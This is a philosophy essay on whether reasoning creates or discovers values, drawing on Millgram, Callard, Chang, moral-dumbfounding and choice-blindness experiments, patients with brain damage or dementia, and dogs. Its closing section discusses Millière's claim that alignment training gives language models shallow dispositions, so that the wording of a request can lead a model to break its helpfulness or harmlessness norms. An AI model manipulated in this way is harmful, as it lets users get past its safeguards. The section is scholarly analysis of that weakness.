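In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily when her other ends also bear on how to specify it and may conflict. The father's job and his wife's need for the car narrowed his options in this way. In a later book, Richardson considers the objection that people modify their ends by deliberating but cannot do so rationally.

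Kolnai himself had such doubts. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (Millgram 1993) quotes him as calling the specification of ends "shot through with arbitrariness" and even deceitful. The father might well deceive himself by thinking he had worked out what fatherhood requires, when he had actually picked dinner because it suited the client.

Millgram also quotes Sarah Broadie's argument that "be a good father" can't entail "be home for dinner", because the latter is more specific. Adding truths of logic or facts about the daughter's routine doesn't help. A premise that good fathers are home for dinner would complete the inference, but then we have to ask where the father got that premise.

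Millgram answers that people can get such premises from experience. He imagines wanting an entertaining evening when Mummenschanz, a mime troupe unlike anything he has seen, is performing nearby. He can't tell from a friend's description whether the show would be entertaining, but he can find out by going. The father could likewise try a fortnight of dinners and a fortnight of bedtimes and see when his daughter talks to him, which would give him grounds for his choice. But he would be learning about dinners, not discovering that he had preferred them all along, and if both fortnights went equally well, he would still have to pick.

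Specification therefore makes values definite, and often reveals something in the process. In *Ultimate ends*, Richardson (2012) uses examples to argue that people can also rationally adopt an ultimate end, one they value solely for its own sake. The father's case doesn't support that stronger claim, since he never had to reason himself into wanting to be a good father.

### Learning from experience what matters

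Millgram thinks that people can reason their way to new ends by a practical version of induction. His main example is Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. When a tree lost nearly all its leaves, she tried to save it because a replacement would be expensive. It recovered under her care, and she found this thrilling. She concluded that she liked the challenge of reviving living things, and decided that her next job should involve caring for them.

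Millgram compares Michelle's pleasure to seeing milk in the fridge. Someone who sees the milk believes it is there without inferring it from anything else. Similarly, Michelle's pleasure is an immediate judgement that what she is doing is desirable. The judgement can be wrong, as an addict's pleasure shows, but it gives her evidence from which she can generalise.

An instrumentalist will say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has found a new way to get it. Millgram replies that this mistakes her pleasure for her goal, when it is really evidence. People who investigate something usually end up more convinced, but they were looking for the truth, not the feeling of conviction. If someone knows that he finds well-groomed young men with briefcases persuasive, and seeks them out just to acquire convictions, the convictions won't last once he sees what he is doing. But Michelle can see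 what she is doing and still want to look after trees.

The instrumentalist could credit her with another desire that she had from the start. Millgram doubts that the instrumentalist can keep doing this for long. Suppose someone wants a blender and decides on reflection to get a food processor. We could say that he really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. But if he then decides to spend the money on spices, we have to say that he wanted excitement in the kitchen. The supposed desire becomes more and more general and ends up as a desire for happiness, which can't guide him until he has worked out what his happiness would consist in.

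In *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of Millgram's 1997 book, Buckareff is less sure that instrumentalism fails. A man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness may predict that he will enjoy another. If he already wants a beer like that, the prediction and the desire explain why he goes to the pub, and no special kind of practical inference is needed. Millgram accepts this account of some cases, but he thinks that people entering an unfamiliar field have no existing desire that matches what they learn. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says that instrumentalism suits a migrating bird, which needs only a desire to fly south when winter approaches. A chemist who becomes a factory organiser can't have started out with the goals of her new trade.

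Michelle's case is difficult for the consulting view because she apparently didn't value reviving plants before she tried it, so her experience didn't simply reveal an old value. Yet the new element came from her pleasure, and on Millgram's own comparison she didn't infer that pleasure, any more than one infers the milk. She reasoned from one tree to living things in general, which was a conjecture about what else would turn out to be desirable. She might have to withdraw it if she worked in a wildlife hospital and found nursing gulls dull. Practical induction can therefore reveal, fallibly, what is worth caring about. It also helps to make new values, but only with material that experience supplies.

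### Working towards a value one does not yet grasp

Michelle came across her new value by accident, but people also set out to acquire values. *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the usual picture of deliberation, in which an agent puts together the attitudes she already has and works out what they entail. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that this picture can't explain how someone gives herself a new value. If the value follows from her old ones, she was already committed to it, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how acquiring it could be her own doing. Callard adapts this dilemma from Galen Strawson.

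Endorsing a value on reflection doesn't solve the problem. When a person asks whether something she values is really valuable, she judges it from a point of view that already includes that value. If she sets the value aside and asks what someone without it should think, she learns about somebody else. She can instead examine her values as a whole and realise, for example, that as a feminist she ought to value a kind of political activism she doesn't care about. But then she has only learned that she isn't as she ought to be, and she still doesn't value the activism. This is a good argument against the view that a person can create a value just by concluding that she should have it.

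Callard's own answer is *aspiration*, in which someone works towards a value that she only partly understands. Her example is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love music for its own sake but doesn't yet. The student may have to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony. Unlike a classmate who only wants a good grade, she would refuse any shortcut that left her indifferent to music. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that no familiar kind of reason explains what the student is doing, and that she acts on a *proleptic reason* instead. One side of this reason, such as the grade, appeals to her as she is now, and only the music lover she hopes to become will fully understand the other.

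This reverses the usual relation between the earlier self and the later one. The student treats her future self as the standard by which her present efforts succeed or fail, rather than designing that self to suit her present values. Callard denies that this involves causes working backwards in time. The student's present desires may cause her to become a music lover, even though they don't set the standard for what she becomes.

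Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, having a challenge and clearing his mind. As he kept at it, running became easier, he noticed more in it to enjoy, and eventually he loved running itself. At each stage, he had enough ordinary reasons to continue. He also points out that the music student can say something about her goal, if only that people she respects love music and she would like to know why. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect what they pursue intellectually but don't actually desire it.

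These criticisms support the consulting view, because they suggest that aspiration begins with things a person already cares about. But Katsafanas doesn't claim that he loved running when he started, and by his account he deliberately acquired a new value. So aspiration shows that reasoning can help to make a value. A student learning to value music has to decide which recordings to play again, whose advice to trust and whether she is making progress, though these decisions wouldn't work if the music never moved her.

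### Commitment where reasons run out

Suppose the father's firm now offers him a more interesting post that would make him miss two dinners a week. He knows what the post involves and what the dinners are like, and neither option seems better. They aren't exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary wouldn't make the post the better option. If there is nothing more to discover, it seems he can only toss a coin.

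Ruth Chang holds a position that she and Sylvan, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, describe as *hybrid voluntarism*, which says that some reasons exist whatever we will and others are grounded in our commitments. On her view, when the given reasons leave a choice open, the father can commit himself to the dinners and so create a reason for choosing them that he didn't have before. Commitment is more decisive here than it was for Reath, because it settles what the other reasons could not.

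The given reasons limit what people can justify by committing themselves to it. Committing himself to his career wouldn't make it reasonable for the father to leave his daughter alone in the flat. A sceptic might still say that he has simply made a choice, and that sticking to it saves him from having to reconsider. That may be true of some people, but Chang can explain more easily than the sceptic why the father might later feel that taking the post would have been wrong *for him*, while thinking that a colleague who took it made no mistake.

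If Chang is right, this is the clearest case of making among these accounts. There was no fact about whether the father valued the dinners more than the post, and now there is. But he already valued both, so he has made a ranking, not a new value. His will made the ranking after his reasoning had gone as far as it could. In that respect Chang is closer to Frankfurt than to the constitutive view, although the father, unlike someone under a volitional necessity, could have committed himself the other way.

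### Values that no argument conveys

Most parents would say that they didn't come to love their children through this kind of deliberation. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues that people typically come to hold their central values through *direct appreciation*, which is experience of the person or thing they value. She compares two students who believe that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers that includes him. The other has read the plays, probably with a teacher's help, and gradually come to see how good they are. The first student's belief may be well justified, but no list of the plays' merits, however detailed, could have given him the second student's appreciation of them.

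If this is right, the reader of the plays can't fully state his reasons to someone who hasn't had the experience. Ebels-Duggan thinks the same is true of loving a person. An argument for marrying someone would be a poor substitute for knowing them. She thinks it is also true of much devotion to mathematics, sport, religion and natural beauty.

Ebels-Duggan rejects the view, which she attributes to Frankfurt, that love has no reasons. On that view, she says, asking a man why he loves his wife would be like asking why he has a headache, since the answer could only be a cause. She concludes that he has good reasons, because he is aware of his wife's value and deeply convinced of it. She also thinks philosophers are wrong to expect him to put those reasons into words.

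The father would recognise this description. But a person who can't state his reasons is hard to tell from someone who only feels that he has them. A cult member may be just as sure of his leader's worth, and just as firm that outsiders can't understand. Ebels-Duggan accepts that an inarticulate lover can marry unwisely. Further experience may correct the cult member, as it can correct Millgram's judgements of pleasure, though this will be slow if the leader controls what he experiences.

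One of her footnotes raises another difficulty. She observes that expectant parents are ready to love a child before they have any experience of the child or know anything about them, and she thinks this is right. She explains that it is appropriate because every person has incomparable value, but parents could accept that general claim without meeting anyone in particular.

If she is right, direct appreciation reveals a thing's worth and so gives a person a new value, while argument does neither. This counts against any constitutive view on which people must be able to defend what they value, because many of their deepest attachments would then not count as values. A view on which they need only be able to assess their values is less vulnerable to this objection. The student who loves Shakespeare can go back to a play that disappointed him and ask whether the fault lay in the play or in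 the production, even if he can't say what makes *King Lear* great.

### Whether a value's origin settles its nature

A defender of the consulting view can point out that all these people started from something they hadn't reasoned their way to. The father loved his daughter, Michelle enjoyed saving her tree, and Katsafanas liked being outdoors. Frankfurt would expect this, since he thought a person who set aside all her cares would have nothing to reason from. The constraint model also requires prior cares.

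But it doesn't follow that reasoning *only* finds and applies values. It can make new values from cares it didn't create, as a baker makes bread from flour she didn't mill. The father's dinners and his later ranking weren't among the cares he started with, so the consulting view has to drop the word "only". This is a small change to the view if people's cares are mostly definite already and reasoning fills in the details. It is a larger one if their cares are mostly vague, as experiments in which people seem to construct their preferences on the spot may suggest.

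The reply also assumes that anything that comes before reasoning must be independent of it in nature. A thing's origin sometimes determines what it is, as a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. But a chair is a chair whether a carpenter or a machine made it, and values seem more like chairs. Suppose another father has always come home for dinner because his own father did, and has never thought about it. He misses the dinners when he travels, turns down invitations for them, and is ashamed when he forgets. He seems to value them as much as the father who reasoned about them.

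If the second father has the same value as the first, the origin of a value can't settle which view is right. The second father's unthinking habit doesn't support the consulting view, because he can still reason about it. Nor do the first father's deliberations support the constitutive view, since the second has the same value without them.

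## Experiments on what reasoning does to values

Invented examples like the two fathers show what is possible, but not how much reasoning contributes to the values people actually have. Psychologists and neurologists have looked for evidence by asking people for their reasons, secretly reversing their answers, and testing patients with brain damage or dementia.

### What an experiment can test

Four of the five claims about reasoning and values are that people need reasoning to acquire values (a), to keep them in order (c), to know what they are (d) and to act on them (e). Researchers can test these claims by getting people to reason, or by finding people who reason badly, and seeing what changes.

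Claim (b), that without practical reasoning an attitude wouldn't count as a value at all, is harder to test. Suppose a man lost all ability to reason about what to do, but still brightened whenever his daughter came in and fretted when she was late. A defender of the consulting view would say that he still valued her. A defender of the constitutive view would say that he was still attached to her but no longer valued her. A brain scan or further observation wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two could agree about everything observed and still disagree about whether to call his attachment a value.

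Evidence could still make one answer more attractive. If people's attachments regularly broke down when they lost the ability to reason, that ability would seem to be part of having a value. It would seem more like something that merely accompanies values if the attachments stayed just as steady.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a value before they can measure one. In *Attitudes and Values*, Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) describe attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. They write that psychologists have defined values as abstract ideals that guide people's lives. By this definition, family loyalty could be one of the sister's values, but her love for her epileptic brother would not be. Other experiments use moral opinions, job offers or snacks, which are even less like her love for him.

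### Asking people why

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people to rate how important ideals such as equality are as guiding principles in their lives. Most people rate such ideals highly but have trouble saying why. The psychologist Greg Maio calls values "the backstops for arguments" in *Values with Greg Maio*, an episode of the podcast Opinion Science. People appeal to equality to defend a policy, but they can rarely defend equality itself.

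*Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) tested the idea that values are beliefs which most people share and few question. It followed work by William McGuire, who found in the 1960s that people firmly believed in brushing their teeth every day but couldn't explain why, and quickly changed their minds after reading a paragraph or two against it.

In the first of Maio and Olson's three experiments, people changed their ratings of particular values after analysing their reasons for them. Someone who already knew why she valued equality would presumably give it the same rating after going through her reasons, so Maio and Olson took the change as a sign that people have little support for their values. The second experiment confirmed this, because the ratings changed only when the researchers hadn't given people any support for the values. In the third, the effect held across people who differed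 in various ways.

That experiment also bears on (d), the claim that people need reasoning to know what they value. If analysing reasons gave people a clearer view of their values, their new ratings should have predicted their related attitudes better. Instead, they predicted those attitudes less well among high self-monitors, who tend to adapt what they say and do to whoever they are with. So being asked for reasons may lead some people to say what sounds defensible, which is a poor way to find out what they value.

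Reasoning seems to do more to protect values than to produce them. In the interview, Maio describes writing a couple of pages against equality, using examples such as hiring quotas. He recalls that readers' ratings of equality moved by something like 30 to 50 per cent, though he had expected people to be too attached to the ideal to give it up. Ratings didn't move among people who had first thought about arguments for equality or about how to answer attacks on it. He gave these figures from memory, and people who lower a rating after reading a message may raise it again a week later. If he is right, people can acquire a value without arguments but need arguments to keep it when somebody attacks it.

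Reasoning also seems to help people act on their values, as (e) suggests. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) used a standard task in which participants divide points between members of their own group and another, where the groups mean almost nothing to them. Those who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality divided the points more equally. The researchers had predicted that thinking about reasons would have this effect beyond any effect of simply being reminded of the value.

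Giving reasons may not be essential, though. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments with the same kind of task. People shared more equally after considering a typical case of equality than an unusual one, whether they gave reasons for valuing equality in that case or only read about it. A familiar example may help because people can't tell what to do from an abstract ideal alone. When Maio's team asked for examples of protecting the environment, people in Brazil mentioned saving water, while people in Britain mentioned recycling.

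### Judgements that people can't defend

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues thought that people sometimes keep a moral judgement when they have no reason for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, they read 31 students at the University of Virginia a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. The two use contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged the students' objections. When they mentioned birth defects, for example, he could point to the contraception.

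At first, 20 per cent of the students said what the siblings did was all right. By the end 32 per cent thought so, but most still condemned it, and some said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. In his view, people feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act wrong because of it, and only then look for reasons. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a later report by Haidt and Fredrik Björklund that giving people something else to keep in mind made them more dumbfounded, but didn't change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. We would expect this if the judgements didn't depend on conscious reasoning.

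The students may have had reasons that the interviewer had disallowed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, first asked 24 students how believable they found the story. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating was only about 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

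In their second study, the researchers repeated much of Haidt's interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that the act was harmless. The researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they shouldn't have dropped their earlier reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

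In the third study, the researchers looked for students who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Only four of these 14 had condemned the act. When interviewed, one of the four withdrew her judgement, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only meant to report what most people think. That left one student who was dumbfounded in Haidt's sense. Considered on its own, disgust predicted condemnation, but it no longer did once the researchers took into account whether students believed the siblings' relationship would survive.

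This criticism of Haidt's interview is convincing, but it is less clear that the students' reasons produced their judgements. Royzman and colleagues accept that people tend to infer harm once they have judged something wrong, so some students may have condemned the siblings first and come to believe their reason, that the siblings would suffer, only afterwards. Uhlmann and Zhu add that people were dumbfounded more often when defending their judgement of an offensive but harmless act than when defending their judgement of a harmful one. They were dumbfounded less often when they explained what the offensive act revealed about the person's character. How much people can say therefore depends partly on what the researcher asks them to justify.

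The dispute bears mainly on (a), though it concerns moral judgements rather than values. If Haidt is right, such judgements can arise and last without reasoning. But his students could still reason, since they searched for reasons, recognised when one had failed and tried another. Their difficulty in defending their judgements would count against a constitutive view only if that view required people to defend their values successfully.

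### Defending an opinion one didn't give

People can also give good reasons for an opinion that isn't theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, such as that society should put citizens' personal integrity before their welfare. Others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government may monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

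The questionnaire used a magic trick. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off, stuck to the back of the clipboard, and exposed a new version of the statements in which two meant the opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden would now appear to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

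In about a third of the trials about principles and nearly half of those about current issues, participants noticed the reversal while reading. A few more said afterwards that something had felt wrong, but 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many then defended it. Three raters, who didn't know the participants' original answers, judged how far each explanation supported the statement. By their unanimous verdict, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their own opinion at least once.

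Many participants seemed to care about these questions. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues resist concluding that these people had no real opinions to begin with, because they would then have to say that half the Swedish population had no articulate attitudes about the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also think their results are hard to explain for theories like Haidt's, on which gut feelings produce moral judgements. If people had such feelings about surveillance, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them.

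The experiment does undermine one way of finding out what people value. Watson settled for identifying people's values with the aims and principles they are willing to defend, but about half of these participants willingly defended something they had rejected minutes before. For (d), then, a fluent defence is weak evidence that the speaker held the value before she was asked.

We might expect the sister to do better, and to notice if a form said that her brother should manage without her. A rating on a form is one small sign of an opinion, but her love for her brother shows in her evenings, her moods and her plans, and swapping a slip of paper could not reverse all of that. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* gives a reason not to be too confident, because it reports that young people were no better at noticing swaps that concerned themselves. It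 also describes the original experiment of this kind, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. When the researchers handed them the other face, they failed to notice at the time in 87 per cent of cases.

These explanations may also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains, and that people sometimes come to prefer the option they had turned down. Hall and colleagues speculate that some of the reversed opinions might have lasted if they hadn't told participants about the trick. Those opinions would then have come partly from participants' efforts to explain views they didn't hold. Reasoning can evidently help to form an attitude even when people believe they are reporting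 one they already have.

### Preferences that shift during a choice

People can change what they care about while making a decision, even without being tricked. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to imagine looking for their first job in marketing. The students rated how desirable various job features would be and how much weight they would give to the office, commute, salary and holidays.

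After an unrelated task, participants considered two job offers. A company called Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. The other company offered $40,800 and more holiday, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. To make one offer more attractive, the researchers placed one company in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial district.

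When Splendor was in the lively district, 92 per cent of students chose it, and when it was in the dull one, 72 per cent chose its rival. It was sensible for the location to affect their choice, but their other ratings shifted too. Those who chose Splendor now rated its features more favourably overall, and generally gave more weight to the office and the commute, while those who chose its rival moved the other way. The location didn't justify these shifts, since having good restaurants nearby is no reason to care more about having one's own office.

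The students might only have been justifying a decision they had already made, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 80 more students and left out the location. These students were told to put off their decision because another company might buy one of the two employers. They rated everything again while they waited, and once more after choosing. The table shows how far, on average, their desirability ratings favoured Splendor, on a scale from −1 to 1.

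| Final choice | Before seeing the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Students who chose the rival had shifted towards it before deciding. The changes among students who chose Splendor were too small to distinguish from chance. When Simon and colleagues combined desirability with importance, the Splendor group did shift reliably, but only after choosing. So the evidence that preferences shift before a decision comes from one of the two groups. The groups also differed before they saw the offers, which suggests that the students' choices partly reflected existing preferences, as the consulting view implies.

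Later work supports the general finding. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* describes five experiments in which people rated snacks for pleasure and nutrition. After people chose between two snacks, their ratings of both qualities had moved in favour of the snack they picked, and the ratings moved further when the choice was hard.

If the same thing happens with weightier matters, calculating expected desirability is less simple than it looks. The sister valued her brother's safety at 10 and the better job at 2. By the time she turned the job down, its value to her might have dropped to 1, which would make staying look like an easier choice than it was.

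These results bear on (c), since the students' preferences became more orderly as they chose. But nobody asked the students to work out how their preferences fitted together, and Simon and colleagues attribute the shift to the kind of settling that the constraint model describes. Some of the order therefore seems to arise without reasoning, though people may need reasoning to restore it when their values conflict badly.

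It is less clear whether the students acquired new values, since a student who goes back to not minding a cubicle the following week hasn't come to value private offices. Simon et al. (2008) noted that the little evidence on whether such preferences last, which came from a somewhat different kind of experiment, suggested that they tend to stay confined to the decision at hand.

### Good reasoning and poor choices

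Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can still reason well but make disastrous choices. The best known is a man researchers call EVR. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour and some of the surrounding tissue. He remained highly intelligent, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture and couldn't keep a job. He could spend hours comparing restaurants, down to their seating plans, and still not decide where to eat.

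Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy*, examined whether the patient had lost the social knowledge he needed to make decisions. They tested his ability to think of ways to handle social situations, foresee the consequences of an action, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people, or better. Antonio Damasio later described a session in which the patient came up with plenty of sensible options, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

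His case suggests that practical reasoning isn't enough for acting on one's values, which is compatible with (e), since (e) says only that it is necessary. It is harder to say what he lacked. Damasio proposed that emotions normally mark some options as good or bad, and that the damage had cut EVR's reasoning off from these emotions. He may have cared too little about any option for his reasoning to have a basis for choosing. Or he may have had values but been unable to draw on them, much as Harcarik and colleagues distinguish having values from having access to them. We can't determine which from tests about hypothetical situations or from a single patient's history.

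Fellows and Farah (2007), in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*, studied much simpler choices, which involved no uncertainty or planning. They showed people pairs of items, such as foods, and asked which they liked better. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, but picks plums over apples, is choosing inconsistently. Patients with ventromedial damage made more inconsistent choices than either healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

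For (c), this suggests that keeping even simple preferences consistent depends on something besides the ability to think through a problem, which patients like EVR retain. But what the patients liked may have changed from one pair to the next, or it may have stayed the same while they misjudged it. Someone with inconsistent preferences among fruits may also still love her children steadily.

### Stating values with dementia

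Feinberg and Whitlatch (2001), in *Are Persons with Cognitive Impairment Able to State Consistent Choices?*, interviewed 51 people with mild to moderate impairment and their family carers. The patients scored between 13 and 26 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, attention and language. When asked the same questions on another occasion, they gave consistent answers about their preferences and how involved they wanted to be in decisions about their daily lives, even though people with dementia often lose the ability to compare and plan.

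This bears on (d). Consistent answers may still be false, but people with poor memories are less likely to repeat an answer just because they remember giving it, so their answers probably came from something fairly stable. The study gives Jaworska's reading of her patient cases support beyond anecdotes, although giving the same answer twice is a much weaker sign of valuing than an emotional reaction like Martha's.

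Karel and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning in the Capacity to Make Medical Decisions*, tested different kinds of reasoning separately. They compared 20 older men with dementia, 20 with schizophrenia and 19 other patients, all from clinics for American veterans. The men with dementia were worse than the other patients at listing the risks and benefits of treatments and comparing the options. They did about as well at justifying a choice by the activities and abilities they valued, such as getting around on their own, but worse at justifying it by the relationships they valued.

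A man who can't compare two treatments may therefore still say that he wants the one that will let him keep gardening. That fits Jaworska's proposal that carers can do the planning for someone who still has values. It also makes (c) more plausible than (d), since these men had more trouble weighing their options than saying what mattered to them. But a man who chooses a treatment because it will let him garden is still reasoning about means and ends. To study valuing without even that much reasoning, researchers would need people with far more severe dementia. Those people couldn't answer an interviewer's questions, so researchers would have to rely on what they did and how they seemed to feel.

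## Animals and artificial systems that do not reflect

A dog can't answer an interviewer's questions either, but people who live with one usually have some idea of what it feels. A language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a passage will continue, can discuss its values at any length, but nobody knows whether it feels anything. The table applies several accounts of caring and valuing to a dog, to a language model that answers at once, and to one that writes out its reasoning first.

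| Account | What it requires | Dog | Model that answers at once | Model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (caring in the full sense) | Taking a stand on one's own desires | No, it is a wanton | No | Only if it has desires to take a stand on |
| Jaworska (caring) | Lasting emotions centred on something | Probably yes | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Helm (valuing) | Caring about what one cares about | No, though it may care | No good evidence | No good evidence |
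| Lewis (valuing) | Desiring to desire something | Probably not | Only if it has such desires | Only if it has such desires |
| Bratman (valuing) | A policy of giving something weight in deliberation | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, if it has intentions |
| Modest constitutive view | An attitude that its holder can assess and revise | No | Perhaps, if it could reason when asked | Perhaps, if its reasoning can change what it does |

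The last two columns differ less than one might expect, because the same model can often either answer at once or reason first, depending on its setup. The modest constitutive view requires only the capacity to reason, and a model that has this capacity doesn't lose it by answering at once.

### What the brother's dog can't do

Suppose the epileptic brother has a dog. It presses against him when he has a seizure, whines until he sits up, and barely eats while he is in hospital.

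In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that things can be good or bad for an animal like this dog. The dog experiences its own condition as welcome or unwelcome, so food, warmth and company matter from its own point of view, whereas oil is good for an engine only because it keeps the engine working. She thinks this is why people owe animals moral consideration. But she denies that animals can assess their grounds for acting. When the brother falls, the dog sees something to be done and goes to him, but it can't ask whether his fall is a good reason to go.

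Mark Rowlands thinks a creature that can't scrutinise its motives can still act from moral concern. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he separates being responsible for what one does from being moved by moral reasons. A dog isn't responsible, because it can't scrutinise its motives, and nobody should blame it for sleeping through someone's seizure. But if it becomes distressed and crosses the room to them, it may be acting from concern. Rowlands doesn't think the dog also needs the thought that suffering is bad.

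A Kantian may object that if a dog can't scrutinise a motive, the motive simply controls the dog. Rowlands replies that scrutiny is only more thinking. If a feeling can control a creature, so can its judgement about the feeling, and it is hard to see how adding a judgement would give the creature control it lacked. Frankfurt's account of higher-order desires faced much the same objection.

Rowlands's reply works against the claim that reflection is the source of control, but it doesn't show that reflection adds nothing. The sister can ask whether her hovering helps her brother or only calms her own nerves, and leave him alone if she decides it doesn't help. The dog may learn to hover less if he keeps sending it away, but it can't work out that hovering doesn't help him and stop for that reason.

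Korsgaard and Rowlands could agree about everything the dog does and still disagree. Their disagreement doesn't settle whether the dog *values* its owner, since being moved by concern on one occasion is not yet a lasting attachment. Jaworska describes caring as a structure of emotions, which requires more than one such occasion, and the dog's behaviour over weeks seems to meet that requirement. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska might hesitate to say that the dog cares, because they describe caring as characteristic of persons. The dog certainly can't plan ahead as three-year-old Paul did for his hamster. We would also need to rule out that the dog only dislikes the commotion, in which case it would be as content to leave the room as to go to its owner.

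Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, attributes values to animals far more readily. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them back to the membrane of the first cells, which let food in and kept poisons out. Natural selection later added other mechanisms that steer an organism away from dangers before they kill it. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. On this definition, the dog has values, and so does a bacterium that swims towards food.

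But an addict who always chooses heroin also has a systematic preference. The definition therefore does not distinguish valuing from wanting, which is the distinction the consulting and constitutive views are meant to explain. Edelman, Tan and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) about representing people's values as rankings of options. Someone who puts her career before her relationships gets the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

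According to Heylighen, things can be good or bad for a dog because, like any organism, it has to keep rebuilding itself out of food, water and air, and it dies if the process stops. He argues that artificial systems have nothing comparable at stake.

### Caring as a separate obstacle

On the views that base valuing on emotion, the ability to reflect would not be enough to give a language model values. It would also have to care about something. A model could therefore become an excellent reasoner and still have no values. It would be the reverse of Frankfurt's wanton, since it could reflect but would have no concerns of its own to reflect on.

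Heylighen thinks current models are in this position. If the power failed, a model would stop and do nothing to get the power back. In his view, nothing a user types can go well or badly for the model, so it doesn't experience things as good or bad. He admits that a model may produce a sentence such as "that makes me feel anxious", but the sentence doesn't change the model's internal settings, which its developers fixed when they finished training it. The supposed upset remains only in the record of the conversation, and is gone if the user deletes that record.

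Unlike a model, a person who is upset may have changes in her mood, sleep and digestion, and these will affect how she treats the next person she meets. The amnesiac H.M. still had a feeling after he had forgotten what caused it. A model keeps the text but, if Heylighen is right, never had a feeling.

Heylighen's argument depends on the premise that feelings require a body that maintains itself, or something very like one. Philosophers who think feeling depends on how a system processes information would reject that premise, and Heylighen allows that something other than a biological organism might one day have experiences. He also reports that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins now seems convinced that his chatbot is conscious.

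Someone who sided with Dawkins could not yet conclude that the chatbot cares. On Jaworska's account, caring needs emotions that are connected over time, and a model that starts each conversation afresh has almost no such connections. A diary of earlier conversations would give it memories, but we would still need evidence that it was worried on Wednesday because of what it had hoped for on Monday, not just that it could look up what it had written.

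Bratman's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy because it doesn't mention emotion, so nobody would have to show that the machine felt anything. A system that reliably gave someone's safety the same weight whenever it deliberated would have something like a policy. Whether it had a real one would depend on whether it could have intentions, which is also disputed.

### Shallow dispositions and implicit values

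*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière 2025) explains how developers try to make models behave acceptably. A new model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Finally, people or other models compare several of its responses to the same request, and further training makes the kind rated higher more likely. Developers usually want responses that are helpful, honest and harmless.

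Millière argues that this training produces only shallow dispositions. The model learns to respond in certain ways to requests like those in its training, but it doesn't learn to notice when two norms conflict and work out which should give way. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the wording of the request determines which disposition the model acts on. In this it is much like Frankfurt's wanton, who acts on his strongest desire without caring which desire that is.

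Millière's main evidence is that people can still lead these models to break the norms they were trained on. He contrasts them with an employee who wants to help a colleague but also has to protect confidential files. Under pressure she may just do as she is asked, but with time to think she can consider what would happen if she refused, or whether there is another way to help. He thinks research in moral psychology shows that people withstand manipulation better when they deliberate in this way.

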